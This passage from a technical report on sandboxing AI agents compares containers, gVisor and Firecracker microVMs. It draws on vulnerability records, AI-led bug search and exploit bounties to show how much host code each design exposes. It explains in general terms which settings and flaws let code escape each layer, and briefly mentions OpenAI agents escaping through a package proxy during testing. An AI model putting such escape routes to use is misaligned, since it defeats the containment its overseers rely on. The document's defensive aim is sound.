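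The longer records of the two smaller products are also mild, though both include vulnerabilities. The listing *amazon firecracker CVE Vulnerabilities* has five entries for *Firecracker* from 2019 onwards. Two from 2020 concern excessive memory use and a network freeze. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw from January 2026 that could lead to files on the host being overwritten. The flaw was in the jailer, an extra layer meant to confine an attacker who has already escaped from the virtual machine.

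gVisor has at least six. The three in a listing by Vulners include one that gave ordinary users access to restricted files and two that made network details predictable. Another, which releasealert.dev's *google/gvisor CVE History* rates medium, allowed an attacker with administrator rights in a sandbox to shut that sandbox down. Most of these would not help an agent get out.

These records do not separate the effect of a product's size from the effect of the care taken in building it. Amazon built Firecracker and Google built gVisor to run code from strangers, and both companies employ large security teams and chose languages that prevent many memory errors. Artifactory's developers built it for employees and their tools, which are mostly not hostile. Most of Artifactory's summer flaws are missing or faulty permission checks, which can occur in any language, so language alone does not explain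 the difference. The table supports a preference for components designed to face hostile code, but the six products differ too much in purpose, age, language and budget to estimate how much safety an operator gains by removing each thousand lines.

### What attackers use

Lists of exploited flaws avoid one weakness of CVE counts because they leave out flaws that no attacker is known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, counts 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the 100 of 2023. Enterprise software and appliances accounted for 43 of the 90, or 48%, the highest number and share the group has recorded.

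Security and networking products accounted for 21 of these 43, and for almost a quarter of all the year's known zero-days. Common causes were missing input checks and incomplete permission checks, which are basic mistakes. An operator who adds one of these products to a boundary should not assume that it is secure.

The figures are shares of vulnerabilities, not of attacks, so a flaw used against one victim counts the same as a flaw used against thousands. They also include only what someone detected. Charrier and colleagues believe their count of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of company networks is too low, since defenders usually cannot run detection software on those devices. Attackers also choose targets for their value as well as their weakness, so a device that connects a company to the internet is attractive to spies even if its software is no weaker than most. An agent in a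 sandbox, however, can attack only what it can reach from inside.

Operating systems had 39 zero-days, or 44% of the total, up from 33% in 2023. This is a concern for ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel. Browsers had less than 10%, well down from 2021 and 2022, although a modern browser has millions of lines of code and runs programs from every website its user visits. The Google team thinks years of hardening have worked, but adds that attackers have also become better at hiding. If the first explanation is right, a rich company can make very large software hard to attack by spending heavily on it.

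The same report describes several attacks in 2025 that escaped a browser's sandbox. In the cases the team identified, none relied on a general flaw in the sandbox itself. The attackers went through parts of the operating system or software for the graphics hardware. The browser's developers had strengthened their own code, and attackers moved to code that the sandbox depended on but its developers did not control.

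CISA's catalogue has a similar mix of products. In two bulletins from June 2026, CISA (2026) added flaws in networking products from Arista and Cisco, in Google's Chromium browser, and in Splunk Enterprise, which companies use to search their logs. The late-August additions were flaws in Artifactory, the Linux kernel and the file-sharing server ownCloud. Five of these seven are enterprise or networking products. Seven entries are too few to estimate the share across the whole catalogue, but they fit Google's findings for the previous year.

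### Moving Linux's flaws into a different design

Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical as of late 2017 and examined what effect each would have had in an operating system built around a microkernel. A microkernel contains only the most basic functions, and the rest, such as file systems and device drivers, run as separate programs with few privileges. In Linux all of these run inside the kernel, so a flaw in any of them can give an attacker control of the whole machine.

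For the comparison, the researchers imagined a security-critical application that has no faults of its own and uses the network, stored files and the display. They assumed the worst about each flaw, so if its description mentioned a possibility of running arbitrary code, they assumed an attacker could do it. Two of the researchers scored every flaw independently, and the third decided where they disagreed. They excluded three flaws that had too little information, which left 112.

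| Effect of the microkernel design | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The application is unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| The application is unaffected if the microkernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| The application loses a service, such as the network | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can read or change some of the application's data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

A formally verified kernel has a machine-checked mathematical proof that it meets a written specification under stated assumptions. Verification helps with flaws in work that any kernel must do itself, such as managing memory, but not if an attacker can replace the firmware that starts before the kernel. One of the five flaws that showed no improvement allowed this. The study concludes that 96% of the flaws would no longer have been critical, and its results have a statistical uncertainty of about nine percentage points.

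The study is direct evidence for least privilege. It does not test whether small programs have fewer flaws per line, because it assumes that every flaw would still exist. The drivers and file systems would be as long and as faulty as before, but most would no longer be in the application's TCB. An operator can get part of this benefit by moving a risky service out of the host kernel into a program with fewer privileges.

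The 96% figure depends on how "critical" is defined. In 38% of cases the attacker could still read or change some of the application's data, and an operator whose policy forbids one customer's agent from seeing another's files would count many of these as failures. The figure also assumes that the application protects itself, for example by encrypting its files so that a compromised file system cannot read them. The paper acknowledges that most existing applications do not.

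The system that the 2018 study compared with Linux was also hypothetical. It would have provided all of Linux's functions on top of seL4, but nobody had built it, and a real one would have new code with new flaws. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, acknowledges that three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, have had critical vulnerabilities. Heiser co-wrote the 2018 study and is one of seL4's creators, so he had an interest in the result, but he and his co-authors published their verdict on every flaw for others to check.

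The sample also has the usual bias of CVE data. Of the 115 flaws, 74 have CVE numbers from 2016 or 2017, although the list goes back to 1999. Linux's critical flaws built up over a longer period than those two years, so the results mainly reflect what people were searching and reporting then.

### What AI-led search has found

AI models have since made searching for vulnerabilities much cheaper. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a month of tests with Anthropic's model had uncovered flaws including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash machines over a network. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The OpenBSD result somewhat weakens Anthropic's advice to prefer established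 components, because the attackers that old code has survived were slower and more expensive.

The model also found a flaw in a VMM written in a memory-safe language, which normally stops a program from reading or writing memory outside its proper area. A VMM has to work with a virtual machine's raw memory, so its programmers must switch off this protection in places, and the flaw was in one of them. It let a malicious virtual machine write into the VMM's memory on the host. An attacker could easily use this to crash the VMM, but the model failed to build an exploit that took control.

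Crashing a program and taking it over are very different results for an operator. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that finding a flaw and building an exploit are separate abilities, and an attacker needs both. Anthropic's Mythos Preview is good at both. In a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, it turned known flaws into working exploits 181 times, while an earlier Anthropic model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the VMM is therefore some evidence that the product was hard to exploit, though a later model may succeed.

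Anthropic did not name the VMM because its maker had not yet fixed the flaw. AWS published the Firecracker flaw from the table on the same day and thanked Anthropic for reporting it, but neither document says whether the two reports describe the same flaw. In both cases, a memory-safe language had not removed every memory error, but it had limited where such errors could occur, which leaves a reviewer much less code to examine closely.

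Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that its models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% as real, including some that were already known or that developers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the developers of 680 projects, 3,225 of them without outside review. Developers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, released fixes for 629.

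Only about one in eight reported flaws had a fix, and most candidates had not reached a human reviewer. The bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to checking them, fixing them and installing the fixes. This work depends on people, and there are far more findings than people to handle them.

### Whether such search favours small code

A small program should benefit more from this kind of search, because its owner can afford to search all of it repeatedly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small program has 8 serious flaws and a program 100 times as long has 800. Each complete search finds half of the remaining flaws, which the owner then repairs, and its cost is proportional to the amount of code. After six searches the small program has 0.125 flaws left on average, so it probably has none. The large program needs 13 searches to get that low, and each one costs 100 times as much, so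 the total cost is more than 200 times as high.

The owner of the large program also has 800 fixes to write and test, and each one can introduce a new fault. JFrog had to release its fix for CVE-2026-82329 in six branches of Artifactory because customers run different versions. Firecracker's developers had to fix the April flaw in two branches.

The invented example, however, makes search look more effective than it is. Real searches find the easy flaws first, so finding the second half of the flaws takes more work than finding the first. And if today's models cannot recognise some kind of flaw, they will miss it in every round, however small the program, while a better model may find it in an afternoon. Anderson's objection to trial attacks also applies to AI search.

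Anthropic's dashboard also has evidence against small code. wolfSSL, an encryption library designed to be small enough for simple devices, has 13 public CVE records. OpenSSL, its larger and better-known rival, has one, and the whole Linux kernel has two. These counts have all the biases described above, because they depend on where Anthropic looked, how quickly each project publishes and which findings are still secret. But they show that a compact program can contain many flaws after years of use in a field where everyone knows security matters.

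Updates also limit the benefit. The Firecracker flaw affects versions from 1.13.0 onwards, so a search of an earlier version would not have found it. An owner has to search again after each significant change, which adds to the work that grows with the number of features. Small components that rarely change are most likely to stay free of flaws.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but warn of a difficult period first, when attackers may have the advantage. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the most important factor in security. JFrog has an obvious reason to emphasise repair speed over the size of its product, but its own record supports the argument. It had already protected its cloud customers when it announced CVE-2026-82329. Customers who ran Artifactory themselves had to install the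 update, and CISA knew of attacks within five days. An operator who cannot update that quickly needs a component with fewer flaws, or a boundary that holds when the component fails.

The search has so far found flaws in almost everything, but that does not show that nothing is safe. Several of the flaws in components built for isolation only let the attacker cause a crash or control a process that was still confined. The case for small code is strongest where one organisation can search the whole component, repair what it finds and get the repair installed everywhere. Firecracker comes close to meeting these conditions within Amazon's own cloud, but most enterprise products do not.

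### What an exploit is worth

Exploit prices are also evidence, because people who sell working exploits have an incentive to find them and a sense of how hard that is. Google pays researchers who can break out of a restricted environment through the Linux kernel, and in 2022 it raised the maximum reward to $133,337. It opened a similar programme for KVM in 2024, offering $250,000 for a full escape from a virtual machine to the host.

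The reward for KVM is higher even though KVM is part of Linux, not a separate, smaller product. A program that uses the host kernel directly can make hundreds of kinds of system call, while code in a virtual machine can send input to only a small part of KVM. The rewards therefore suggest that the amount of reachable code matters more than the total number of lines. They are weak evidence of exactly how much harder a KVM escape is, since Google sets them partly by how much damage an escape would do and how much it wants researchers' attention.

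The exploits researchers submitted may be more informative than the prices. Google reported in 2023 that 60% of the 42 kernel exploits it had received used io_uring, a component that speeds up reading and writing data. Google responded by switching io_uring off on its production servers. Disabling this one feature closed the route most of the exploits had used, while the rest of the kernel stayed as large as before.

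These prices date from a time when a skilled person had to do most of the work. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Difficult targets can still be expensive. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events behind the July incident used 3 million hours of GPU time. But OpenAI paid for that time to test its models, not to attack Hugging Face, and the escape happened during the testing. A high price for an exploit therefore offers little protection against an agent whose operator is already paying for the attempts.

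## Containers and gVisor

The kernel exploits that Google received suggest that the amount of code an attacker can reach matters more than the total amount. Ordinary containers and gVisor differ mainly in how much host kernel code a program can reach. A program in an ordinary container sends its system calls directly to the host kernel. When a program runs under gVisor, a separate program handles its system calls and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host kernel.

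### Opening a file in an ordinary container

Suppose the billing agent runs a command that prints invoice.py, one of the program's source files. The command has to open the file before it can read it, and on Linux every attempt to open a file leads to the "open" system call or a close variant, as Greptile's *Sandboxing agents at the kernel level* shows by tracing a simple command. The host kernel handles the call in five steps:

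1. The processor switches from the command to the host kernel, which has full control of the machine.
2. The kernel compares the call with the container's list of permitted calls, using a Linux feature called seccomp. The list includes "open" because hardly any program works without it. If a call is not on the list, the program gets an error.
3. The kernel looks up the file's path. The container has its own mount namespace, a private view of the file system, so the search starts at the container's top folder and cannot find the host's other folders.
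4. The kernel checks whether the command's user may read the file. It also applies any rules from AppArmor or SELinux, two optional Linux systems for restricting programs.
5. The kernel's file system code finds the data, a driver reads it from the disk if there is no copy in memory, and the command receives a number, called a file descriptor, that it uses to read the file.

The container also belongs to a control group, which limits its processor time, memory and number of processes. These limits stop an agent from using up the host's resources, but don't affect which files it can open.

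Other namespaces give the container its own network connections, process list and user accounts. Some parts of Linux have no namespace, so the call filter has to cover them. Docker, a widely used container tool, blocks calls that set the system clock or use the kernel's store of keys, both of which containers would otherwise share with the host. It also blocks io_uring, the component that most of the kernel exploits submitted to Google targeted.

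The host kernel does all of this work, including the checks. If an attacker takes control of the kernel through a flaw in any code the command can reach, the namespaces, control groups and filter no longer offer protection. The host kernel is therefore in the TCB of every ordinary container.

### How much of the kernel a container can reach

Linux had 26 million lines in 2018. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) gives almost 42 million for the version in preparation in November, about 31 million of them code and the rest comments and blank lines. Drivers make up more than half of the total, according to Leemhuis's *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark*. Any one server uses few of them, but the kernel without the unused drivers is still far too large for the complete analysis that Anderson required of a reference monitor.

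The number of permitted system calls gives a rough idea of how much of the kernel a container can reach. Docker's documentation says that the default filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counts 361 calls that the filter in Docker 29.5.2 always permits. Some of these are variants for older 32-bit programs, so a single program can use fewer than 361, but it can still use most of what the kernel offers. The filter has to be this permissive because Docker doesn't know what its users will run.

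Copy Fail, a flaw disclosed in April 2026, was in the part of the kernel that lets programs use its encryption functions. Docker's default settings gave containers access to that part. According to Docker (2026), code in a default container could alter the in-memory copies of files that the host and other containers were using. The flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017, and an exploit was public before many Linux distributions had a fix. Eight days after Copy Fail, a researcher disclosed a second flaw, Dirty Frag. InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that either flaw could give an ordinary user administrator rights. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, mentions two other serious kernel flaws from the same period.

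Docker could change its seccomp filter faster than some distributions could repair their kernels, but its first attempt broke networking for many 32-bit programs. A seccomp filter can check a call's number and simple arguments, but not data stored elsewhere in the program's memory, so Docker also had to block a whole group of older network calls to close off the encryption functions completely. The next release restored those calls and added rules for AppArmor and SELinux, which check the operation itself. Hosts with neither system remained less well protected until they received a new kernel.

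Docker's filter has been more useful in other cases. Datadog Security Labs points to several past exploits that it would have blocked, including one for CVE-2022-0185, a 2022 kernel flaw. But the filter only helps if it blocks the system call an attacker needs and is switched on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products for running AI-written code, and one made the kind of setup mistake Lampson warned about by starting its containers in a mode that turns Docker's filter off.

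### Filters without a container

Bubblewrap and Seatbelt restrict a program without a full container. Bubblewrap is a small Linux tool that starts a program in new namespaces where it can access only chosen folders, and it can add a seccomp filter. Seatbelt is part of macOS, whose kernel checks the program's actions against a profile. Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Both suit an agent that works with the user's own files and tools, because nobody has to build a separate environment. The host kernel still enforces every rule and carries out every permitted request, so it is in the TCB, as it is with a container.

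Filter rules are also hard to write for an agent. gVisor's documentation calls filters an excellent way to sandbox a program if the permitted surface can be made small enough, but warns that it is extremely difficult to write a reliable policy for an unknown program. *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers* (Wan, Lo and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that writes the rules automatically by testing a container, recording the system calls it makes and blocking all others. This took less than eleven minutes per container and did not affect regular functions. The method works for a container that does the same job every day, but the billing agent may need a different compiler tomorrow, and a filter based on today's calls might stop it from working.

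### The same request in gVisor

gVisor adds another kernel, called the Sentry, between the agent's program and the host. To the host, the Sentry is an ordinary program with few privileges. Its developers wrote it from scratch and reimplemented the parts of Linux that containers need, including memory management, file systems, process management and networking. They used Go, a memory-safe language. Under gVisor, the command that prints invoice.py works as follows:

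1. The command makes the same system call as before.
2. gVisor intercepts it before the host kernel carries it out. The default method, Systrap, uses seccomp for this. Instead of allowing or refusing the call, seccomp stops it and passes control to gVisor.
3. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of the container's files and checks the command's permissions.
4. Since invoice.py is in a folder on the host, the Sentry makes its own host call to open it. A helper process called the Gofer gave the Sentry access to that folder when the sandbox started.
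5. The Sentry notes the open file in its own table and gives the command a number to use for reading.

The host kernel still reads the file from the disk, but the Sentry makes the request, not the agent's command. Many calls never reach the host. For example, a program that requests its own process number gets it from the Sentry's process table, which is separate from the host's. If the Sentry doesn't implement a Linux feature, the agent cannot use it. Code in a gVisor sandbox therefore could not directly reach the kernel encryption functions that were at fault in Copy Fail.

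The Gofer is a separate process because gVisor's developers assume that an attacker may take over the Sentry. Because the Sentry runs code on behalf of an untrusted program, they did not want it to hold credentials for Google's internal file systems, so they had a process outside the sandbox handle access to those file systems. In the original design, the Sentry could not open host files and had to go through the Gofer each time. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, the default is now directfs, in which the Gofer passes the container's folders to the Sentry at the start and the Sentry opens files in them directly.

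Operators can also do without most file access to the host. gVisor can load a read-only disk image into the Sentry's memory, so reading a file takes no host system call. If the sandbox has no other folders from the host, it doesn't need a Gofer. The billing agent also has to change files, but its changes could go into a temporary layer in memory until the company collects them.

### The host calls that remain

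gVisor's *Security Model* lists the kinds of host call the Sentry may make, although not their number. They include closing files and making second handles to files that are already open, synchronising threads, setting timers and managing signals. The Sentry may also exchange packets with a virtual network device. By default it may not create new network sockets on the host, and it may open files only because directfs is on.

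gVisor (2019) reported that its Sentry implemented 237 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls for the programs inside it and needed at most 68 host system calls, 15 of them for networking. In 2026 Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 host calls on the permitted list. Part of the increase comes from directfs, which needs file calls that the older list left out.

The same researchers recorded which host calls a sandbox used while running simple commands and while loading two large Python libraries. The Sentry used 33 different calls for the commands and 41 for the libraries, compared with 57 and 62 for an ordinary container. The gap in permitted calls is much wider, with 84 for the Sentry and 361 for an ordinary container. This gap matters more because an attacker can use calls that ordinary work never does. These counts don't measure how much kernel code runs behind each call, which researchers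 have had to measure separately.

The separate kernel also hides more of the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov made 28 checks for details that identify the host machine. An ordinary container revealed ten, including the kernel version and disk serial numbers, while gVisor revealed two, the total memory and the machine's product name.

### What a gVisor sandbox trusts

The table applies the earlier test for TCB membership to the property "code in the sandbox cannot take over the host".

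| Component | Result if it fails completely | In the TCB? |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor, memory and firmware | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Host kernel | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Container software and its settings | The agent may start without gVisor, or with the wrong folders | Yes |
| gVisor's start-up code | The Sentry may start without its restrictions | Yes |
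| Host programs with administrator rights that handle the sandbox's output or storage | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Sentry, once running | The attacker controls a process that the host kernel still confines | No |
| Gofer, once running | The attacker can read and change the container's files | No |

gVisor leaves every component that an ordinary container trusts in the TCB and adds its own start-up code, which needs administrator rights to set up networking. By this strict definition, it makes the TCB slightly larger. But the agent can reach much less of the host kernel, and it normally has to take over the Sentry before it can freely make even the remaining system calls.

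The Sentry is in the TCB for other properties, including isolation between containers that share a sandbox, because a single Sentry serves them all. If two customers' agents share a sandbox, one flaw in the Sentry may expose one customer's files to the other. gVisor's introduction for security researchers therefore recommends a separate sandbox for each customer. The Sentry also enforces file permissions inside the sandbox, so a rule that the agent may read a shared file but not change it can depend on the Sentry.

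The Sentry reimplements too much of Linux to be very small, but its developers try to limit the number of flaws in it. They leave out features that containers rarely need, such as most device drivers, and they keep code that bypasses Go's memory protection in specially named files so that reviewers can find it. They don't allow C code in the Sentry, and they continuously test it with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. These measures reduce the number of flaws but can't guarantee that none remain, so the restrictions on the Sentry are still necessary.

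### When an escape takes two flaws

gVisor's introduction claims that an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to get out, and that the two share no code. The Sentry comes first because it answers the agent's calls. An attacker who takes it over then controls a process with few privileges and a short list of host calls, and needs a flaw in the host kernel that is reachable through those calls. CVE-2026-95702, the gVisor flaw from October 2026, would have completed only the first of these stages.

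gVisor's kernel and the host kernel share no code, so one programming mistake is unlikely to affect both. With an ordinary container, an attacker needs only one flaw in the host kernel and can search for it through hundreds of system calls.

The claim doesn't cover every route to the host. The agent's program runs directly on the processor, where some events, such as interrupts, trigger host kernel code without a system call. gVisor's *Security Model* mentions a past flaw, POPSS, that attackers could exploit just by running code, and that also affected the Xen hypervisor. gVisor also offers little defence against flaws in the processor itself.

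A program can also affect the host through a Sentry that is working correctly. When the agent reads a file, the Sentry may have to make a read call to the host. The agent can't choose that call's exact arguments, which rules out many attacks. But if ordinary reads could trigger a flaw in the host kernel, the agent might be able to exploit it without also needing a flaw in the Sentry.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw in the Sentry and a 10% chance of finding one in the host kernel code that the Sentry can reach. If the two are independent, the chance of getting through both is 2%. If there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that bypasses the Sentry, the total is about 3%. Halving the chance of finding a flaw in the Sentry would reduce the total only to about 2%, because the 1% chance of bypassing it is unchanged.

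The two-flaw claim also does not apply to anything the sandbox is allowed to use. gVisor would not have blocked the route that OpenAI's agents took through their package proxy. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a managed version of gVisor, warns that databases, other containers and storage drivers are outside the sandbox and need their own protection. Some storage drivers have privileged access to the host, so one flaw in such a driver may be enough to take over the machine.

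### Settings that weaken the boundary

GPU support is the clearest exception to the two-flaw claim. According to gVisor's *GPU Support*, the Sentry passes supported GPU requests almost unchanged to the NVIDIA driver on the host. The driver is part of the host kernel, so a flaw in how it handles one of those requests can lead to an escape even if the Sentry has no flaw. In the invented example, a 15% chance of such a driver flaw would raise the total from about 3% to more than 17%. gVisor still blocks GPU requests it doesn't support and still protects the rest of the kernel. The billing agent doesn't need a GPU, so its operator can leave GPU support off, which is the default.

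Directfs has a smaller effect. It lets an attacker who has taken over the Sentry open files without the Gofer, but only inside folders that the Gofer has handed over. The call filter also stops the Sentry from following symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. When directfs became the default, gVisor (2023) acknowledged that the change reduced reliance on call filters and increased reliance on Linux's own file isolation. The Sentry also gained the power to override ordinary file permissions, which it needs to do the Gofer's former work. Operators can turn directfs off, which makes the filters stricter but file access slower. Some gVisor documentation still describes the Sentry as unable to open files, so an operator who relies on that description may trust more of the host kernel than intended.

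Operators also choose how gVisor intercepts system calls. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, Systrap became the default in mid-2023 and is faster inside a virtual machine, while the KVM alternative is usually fastest directly on a physical machine. The choice also affects security because the two methods depend on different parts of the host kernel. Under Systrap, seccomp both intercepts the agent's calls and filters the Sentry's, so a serious flaw in seccomp might weaken both layers. The KVM method avoids that overlap but adds KVM's own code to what the sandbox relies on. gVisor's documentation does not rank the two for security, and warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself.

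Other options give the sandbox more direct contact with the host. For speed, an operator can let programs use the host's networking code instead of the Sentry's, but this exposes the host's code to the agent. *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) describes a demonstration with three AI agents that used several such options. The demonstration turned on GPU support with all its optional features. It also let sandboxes share local communication sockets with the host so that one agent could control a separate sandbox where its code ran. The options were part of the machine's general gVisor settings, so they applied to more sandboxes than the one that needed them. All of them are off unless someone explicitly turns them on, which at least makes them easy to find in a review.

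### gVisor for AI agents

Developers used gVisor to run untrusted code before AI agents became common. Dangerzone, a program for opening suspicious documents, already ran its document converter in a container with no network access, few privileges and a system call filter. *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024), published by gVisor, describes how Dangerzone's developers added gVisor to reduce the attack surface further. Agents need similar isolation, and claude.ai runs its code in gVisor. The project's website is now titled *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* and emphasises fast starts and low memory use, which matter to companies that open and close thousands of sandboxes. System calls are slower in gVisor, and some programs don't work.

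Many companies use Kubernetes to run their containers across large numbers of machines. Its Agent Sandbox project adds tools for starting, pausing and keeping sandboxes that an agent uses over a long period. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows that an operator can choose gVisor for any of these sandboxes with one line of configuration, or choose Kata Containers to give each sandbox its own kernel in a virtual machine. The project's interface was still in alpha in April 2026, so details may change.

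gVisor is an optional addition to the basic Agent Sandbox configuration. If an operator leaves out the line, Kubernetes uses the cluster's default way of running containers, which is usually an ordinary container on the host kernel. The agent works just as well, and the configuration still calls the result a sandbox. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. Operators can correct it by making the cluster reject any agent sandbox that doesn't name an approved type of isolation. The project's instructions also include a command that lists which sandboxes are set to use gVisor.

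## MicroVMs

Unlike gVisor, which imitates parts of Linux, a virtual machine gives each sandbox a complete guest kernel, usually ordinary Linux. This kernel uses a virtual disk and network card instead of the host's real ones. Operators assume that the agent may take over the guest kernel, so they rely on other components to contain the agent. A microVM is a virtual machine run by a deliberately small virtual machine monitor (VMM) that emulates few devices.

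### Why control of the guest kernel is not control of the host

Processors give kernels more power than ordinary programs. On Intel and AMD machines, kernels run at a privilege level called ring 0 and programs run at ring 3. Hardware virtualisation adds a separate division. On Intel processors, the host kernel and hypervisor run in "root mode", and everything inside a virtual machine runs in "non-root mode". *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer who works on the company's agent sandboxes, explains that the guest kernel has ring 0 powers only in non-root mode. It therefore has full control of the virtual machine but no control over the host.

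The processor enforces this in two ways. First, it applies a second translation to every memory address the guest uses, with tables that only the hypervisor can change. The guest kernel can rearrange its own memory, but it cannot reach host memory that is missing from those tables. Second, the processor stops the guest and switches to the hypervisor whenever the guest tries certain privileged operations, such as contacting a virtual device. This switch is called an exit.

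If the billing agent exploits Copy Fail inside a virtual machine, it can alter only the guest kernel's in-memory copies of files, not the host's. The agent becomes administrator of a machine that contains only its own work. The operator also avoids the compromise that Docker has to make with its call filter because, as *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) points out, a guest kernel can offer all its features without weakening the boundary.

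### Writing to a virtual disk

The path of a disk write shows which components still handle the agent's data. Suppose the billing agent corrects a line in invoice.py and saves the file. With KVM as the hypervisor and Firecracker as the VMM, the write goes through six steps:

1. The agent's program makes the "write" system call, and the processor switches to the guest kernel.
2. The guest kernel checks permissions, and its file system works out which numbered blocks of the virtual disk hold the file. It usually keeps the new data in the guest's memory for a while.
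3. When the guest kernel is ready to save the data, its disk driver places a request in memory that the VMM can also read. The request gives a block number and the location of the data. Its format follows virtio, a standard for virtual devices.
4. The driver notifies the virtual disk. This causes an exit, and KVM passes the notification to the VMM.
5. The VMM reads the request, checks that it stays within the virtual machine's own disk and memory, and makes a system call to write the data to the disk image. This is a file on the host that holds the virtual disk's contents.
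6. The host kernel writes to the disk image. The VMM then marks the request as finished, and KVM signals the guest.

An attacker who controls the guest kernel controls the first three steps and can put anything in the request. KVM and the VMM must therefore treat everything they receive from the guest as hostile. A missing check in step 5 could let the guest write into the VMM's own memory.

Agache and colleagues gave Firecracker virtual disks instead of shared folders, so the host kernel never handles the name, folder or permissions of a guest file such as invoice.py. They chose this design because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only read and write blocks cannot reach much of the host's file system code. Bhardwaj prefers virtual disks for speed as well, because a shared folder causes a VM exit for every file operation.

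The risk can return when the company collects the agent's work. If an administrator opens the disk image on the host, the host kernel's file system code has to parse data structures that the agent may have written. The company can avoid this by opening the image inside another microVM and copying out only the changed source files.

### Firecracker

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short programs for its customers. Lambda originally separated customers with virtual machines and separated a single customer's programs with containers. AWS wanted to put thousands of programs from different customers on one server, but traditional virtual machines used too much memory and started too slowly. Firecracker runs each program in its own microVM. AWS released it as open source in December 2018.

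Firecracker's designers kept KVM but replaced QEMU, the VMM most people used with it. They started from crosvm, Google's VMM for Chromebooks, and their main change was to delete code. By 2020 Firecracker had roughly 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU. QEMU can emulate more than 40 devices, while Firecracker emulated only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard code took fewer than 50 lines and the disk code about 1,400. Firecracker could not boot Windows and, according to AWS's *Announcing the Firecracker Open Source Technology*, it gives guests no access to accelerators such as GPUs.

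Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust, a memory-safe language. Bhardwaj, who worked on crosvm at Google, recalls that many past escapes targeted QEMU's device code, which is written in C and lacks that protection.

The designers also planned for the possibility that an attacker takes over the VMM. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer puts Firecracker in its own sandbox. The jailer gives Firecracker a private folder containing little besides its own executable and the microVM's disk image, places it in separate namespaces and removes its administrator rights. A seccomp filter then allows 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 device commands, most of which KVM requires. QEMU can need up to 270 different system calls. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is therefore in much the same position as one who takes over gVisor's Sentry.

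crosvm divides the VMM further by confining each device separately, so that an attacker who takes over the virtual network card cannot reach the disk. Firecracker runs all of a microVM's devices in one process. A flaw in its network code could expose that microVM's disk image, though not those of other microVMs.

These details describe Firecracker in 2020, and it has gained features since. The release notes for version 1.14.0, from December 2025, list a new type of storage device and a way to add memory to a running microVM. Version 1.16.0, from June 2026, includes a preview of adding and removing devices over PCI, a standard way to connect hardware. The 2020 paper listed the lack of PCI as one of Firecracker's simplifications. CVE-2026-5747, the April flaw described earlier, was in the PCI code, according to NIST's record. Operators still benefit from the small design if they leave such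 optional features off.

Lambda is also evidence of how Firecracker performs under hostile conditions. By 2020 Lambda was handling trillions of requests a month and running arbitrary programs from hundreds of thousands of customers. But AWS also followed practices that don't come with Firecracker. It replaced every Lambda microVM after at most 12 hours, updated hosts by rebuilding them from a new system image, and checked that the updates had reached every machine.

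### What stays in the TCB

The "micro" in microVM describes the VMM. Bhardwaj stresses that it doesn't describe the guest, which can be a full Linux system with many gigabytes of memory. The word doesn't describe the TCB either. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a vendor's argument for microVMs, counts about 250,000 lines of trusted code for a virtual machine but leaves out the host kernel.

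KVM alone had about 120,000 lines of code in 2020, more than twice as many as Firecracker, and it runs inside the host kernel with full control of the machine. The rest of the host kernel allocates memory and processor time, writes to the disk images and carries network traffic. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that using these parts of Linux gives Firecracker a larger TCB. They accepted this because good schedulers and memory managers can take decades to develop, and because AWS's staff already knew how to run Linux. They also considered much smaller hypervisors, but found none mature enough for AWS. According to the project's own introduction, Firecracker's security depends on a well-configured Linux host.

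The table applies the test from the earlier sections to the property "code in the sandbox cannot take over the host".

| Component | Result if it fails completely | In the TCB? |
|---|---|---|
| Host processor, memory and firmware | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Host kernel, including KVM | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Jailer and start-up settings | Firecracker may start without its restrictions | Yes |
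| Host programs with administrator rights that read the guest's output or disk image | The attacker can control the host | Yes |
| Firecracker, once the jailer has confined it | The attacker controls a process that the host kernel still confines | No |
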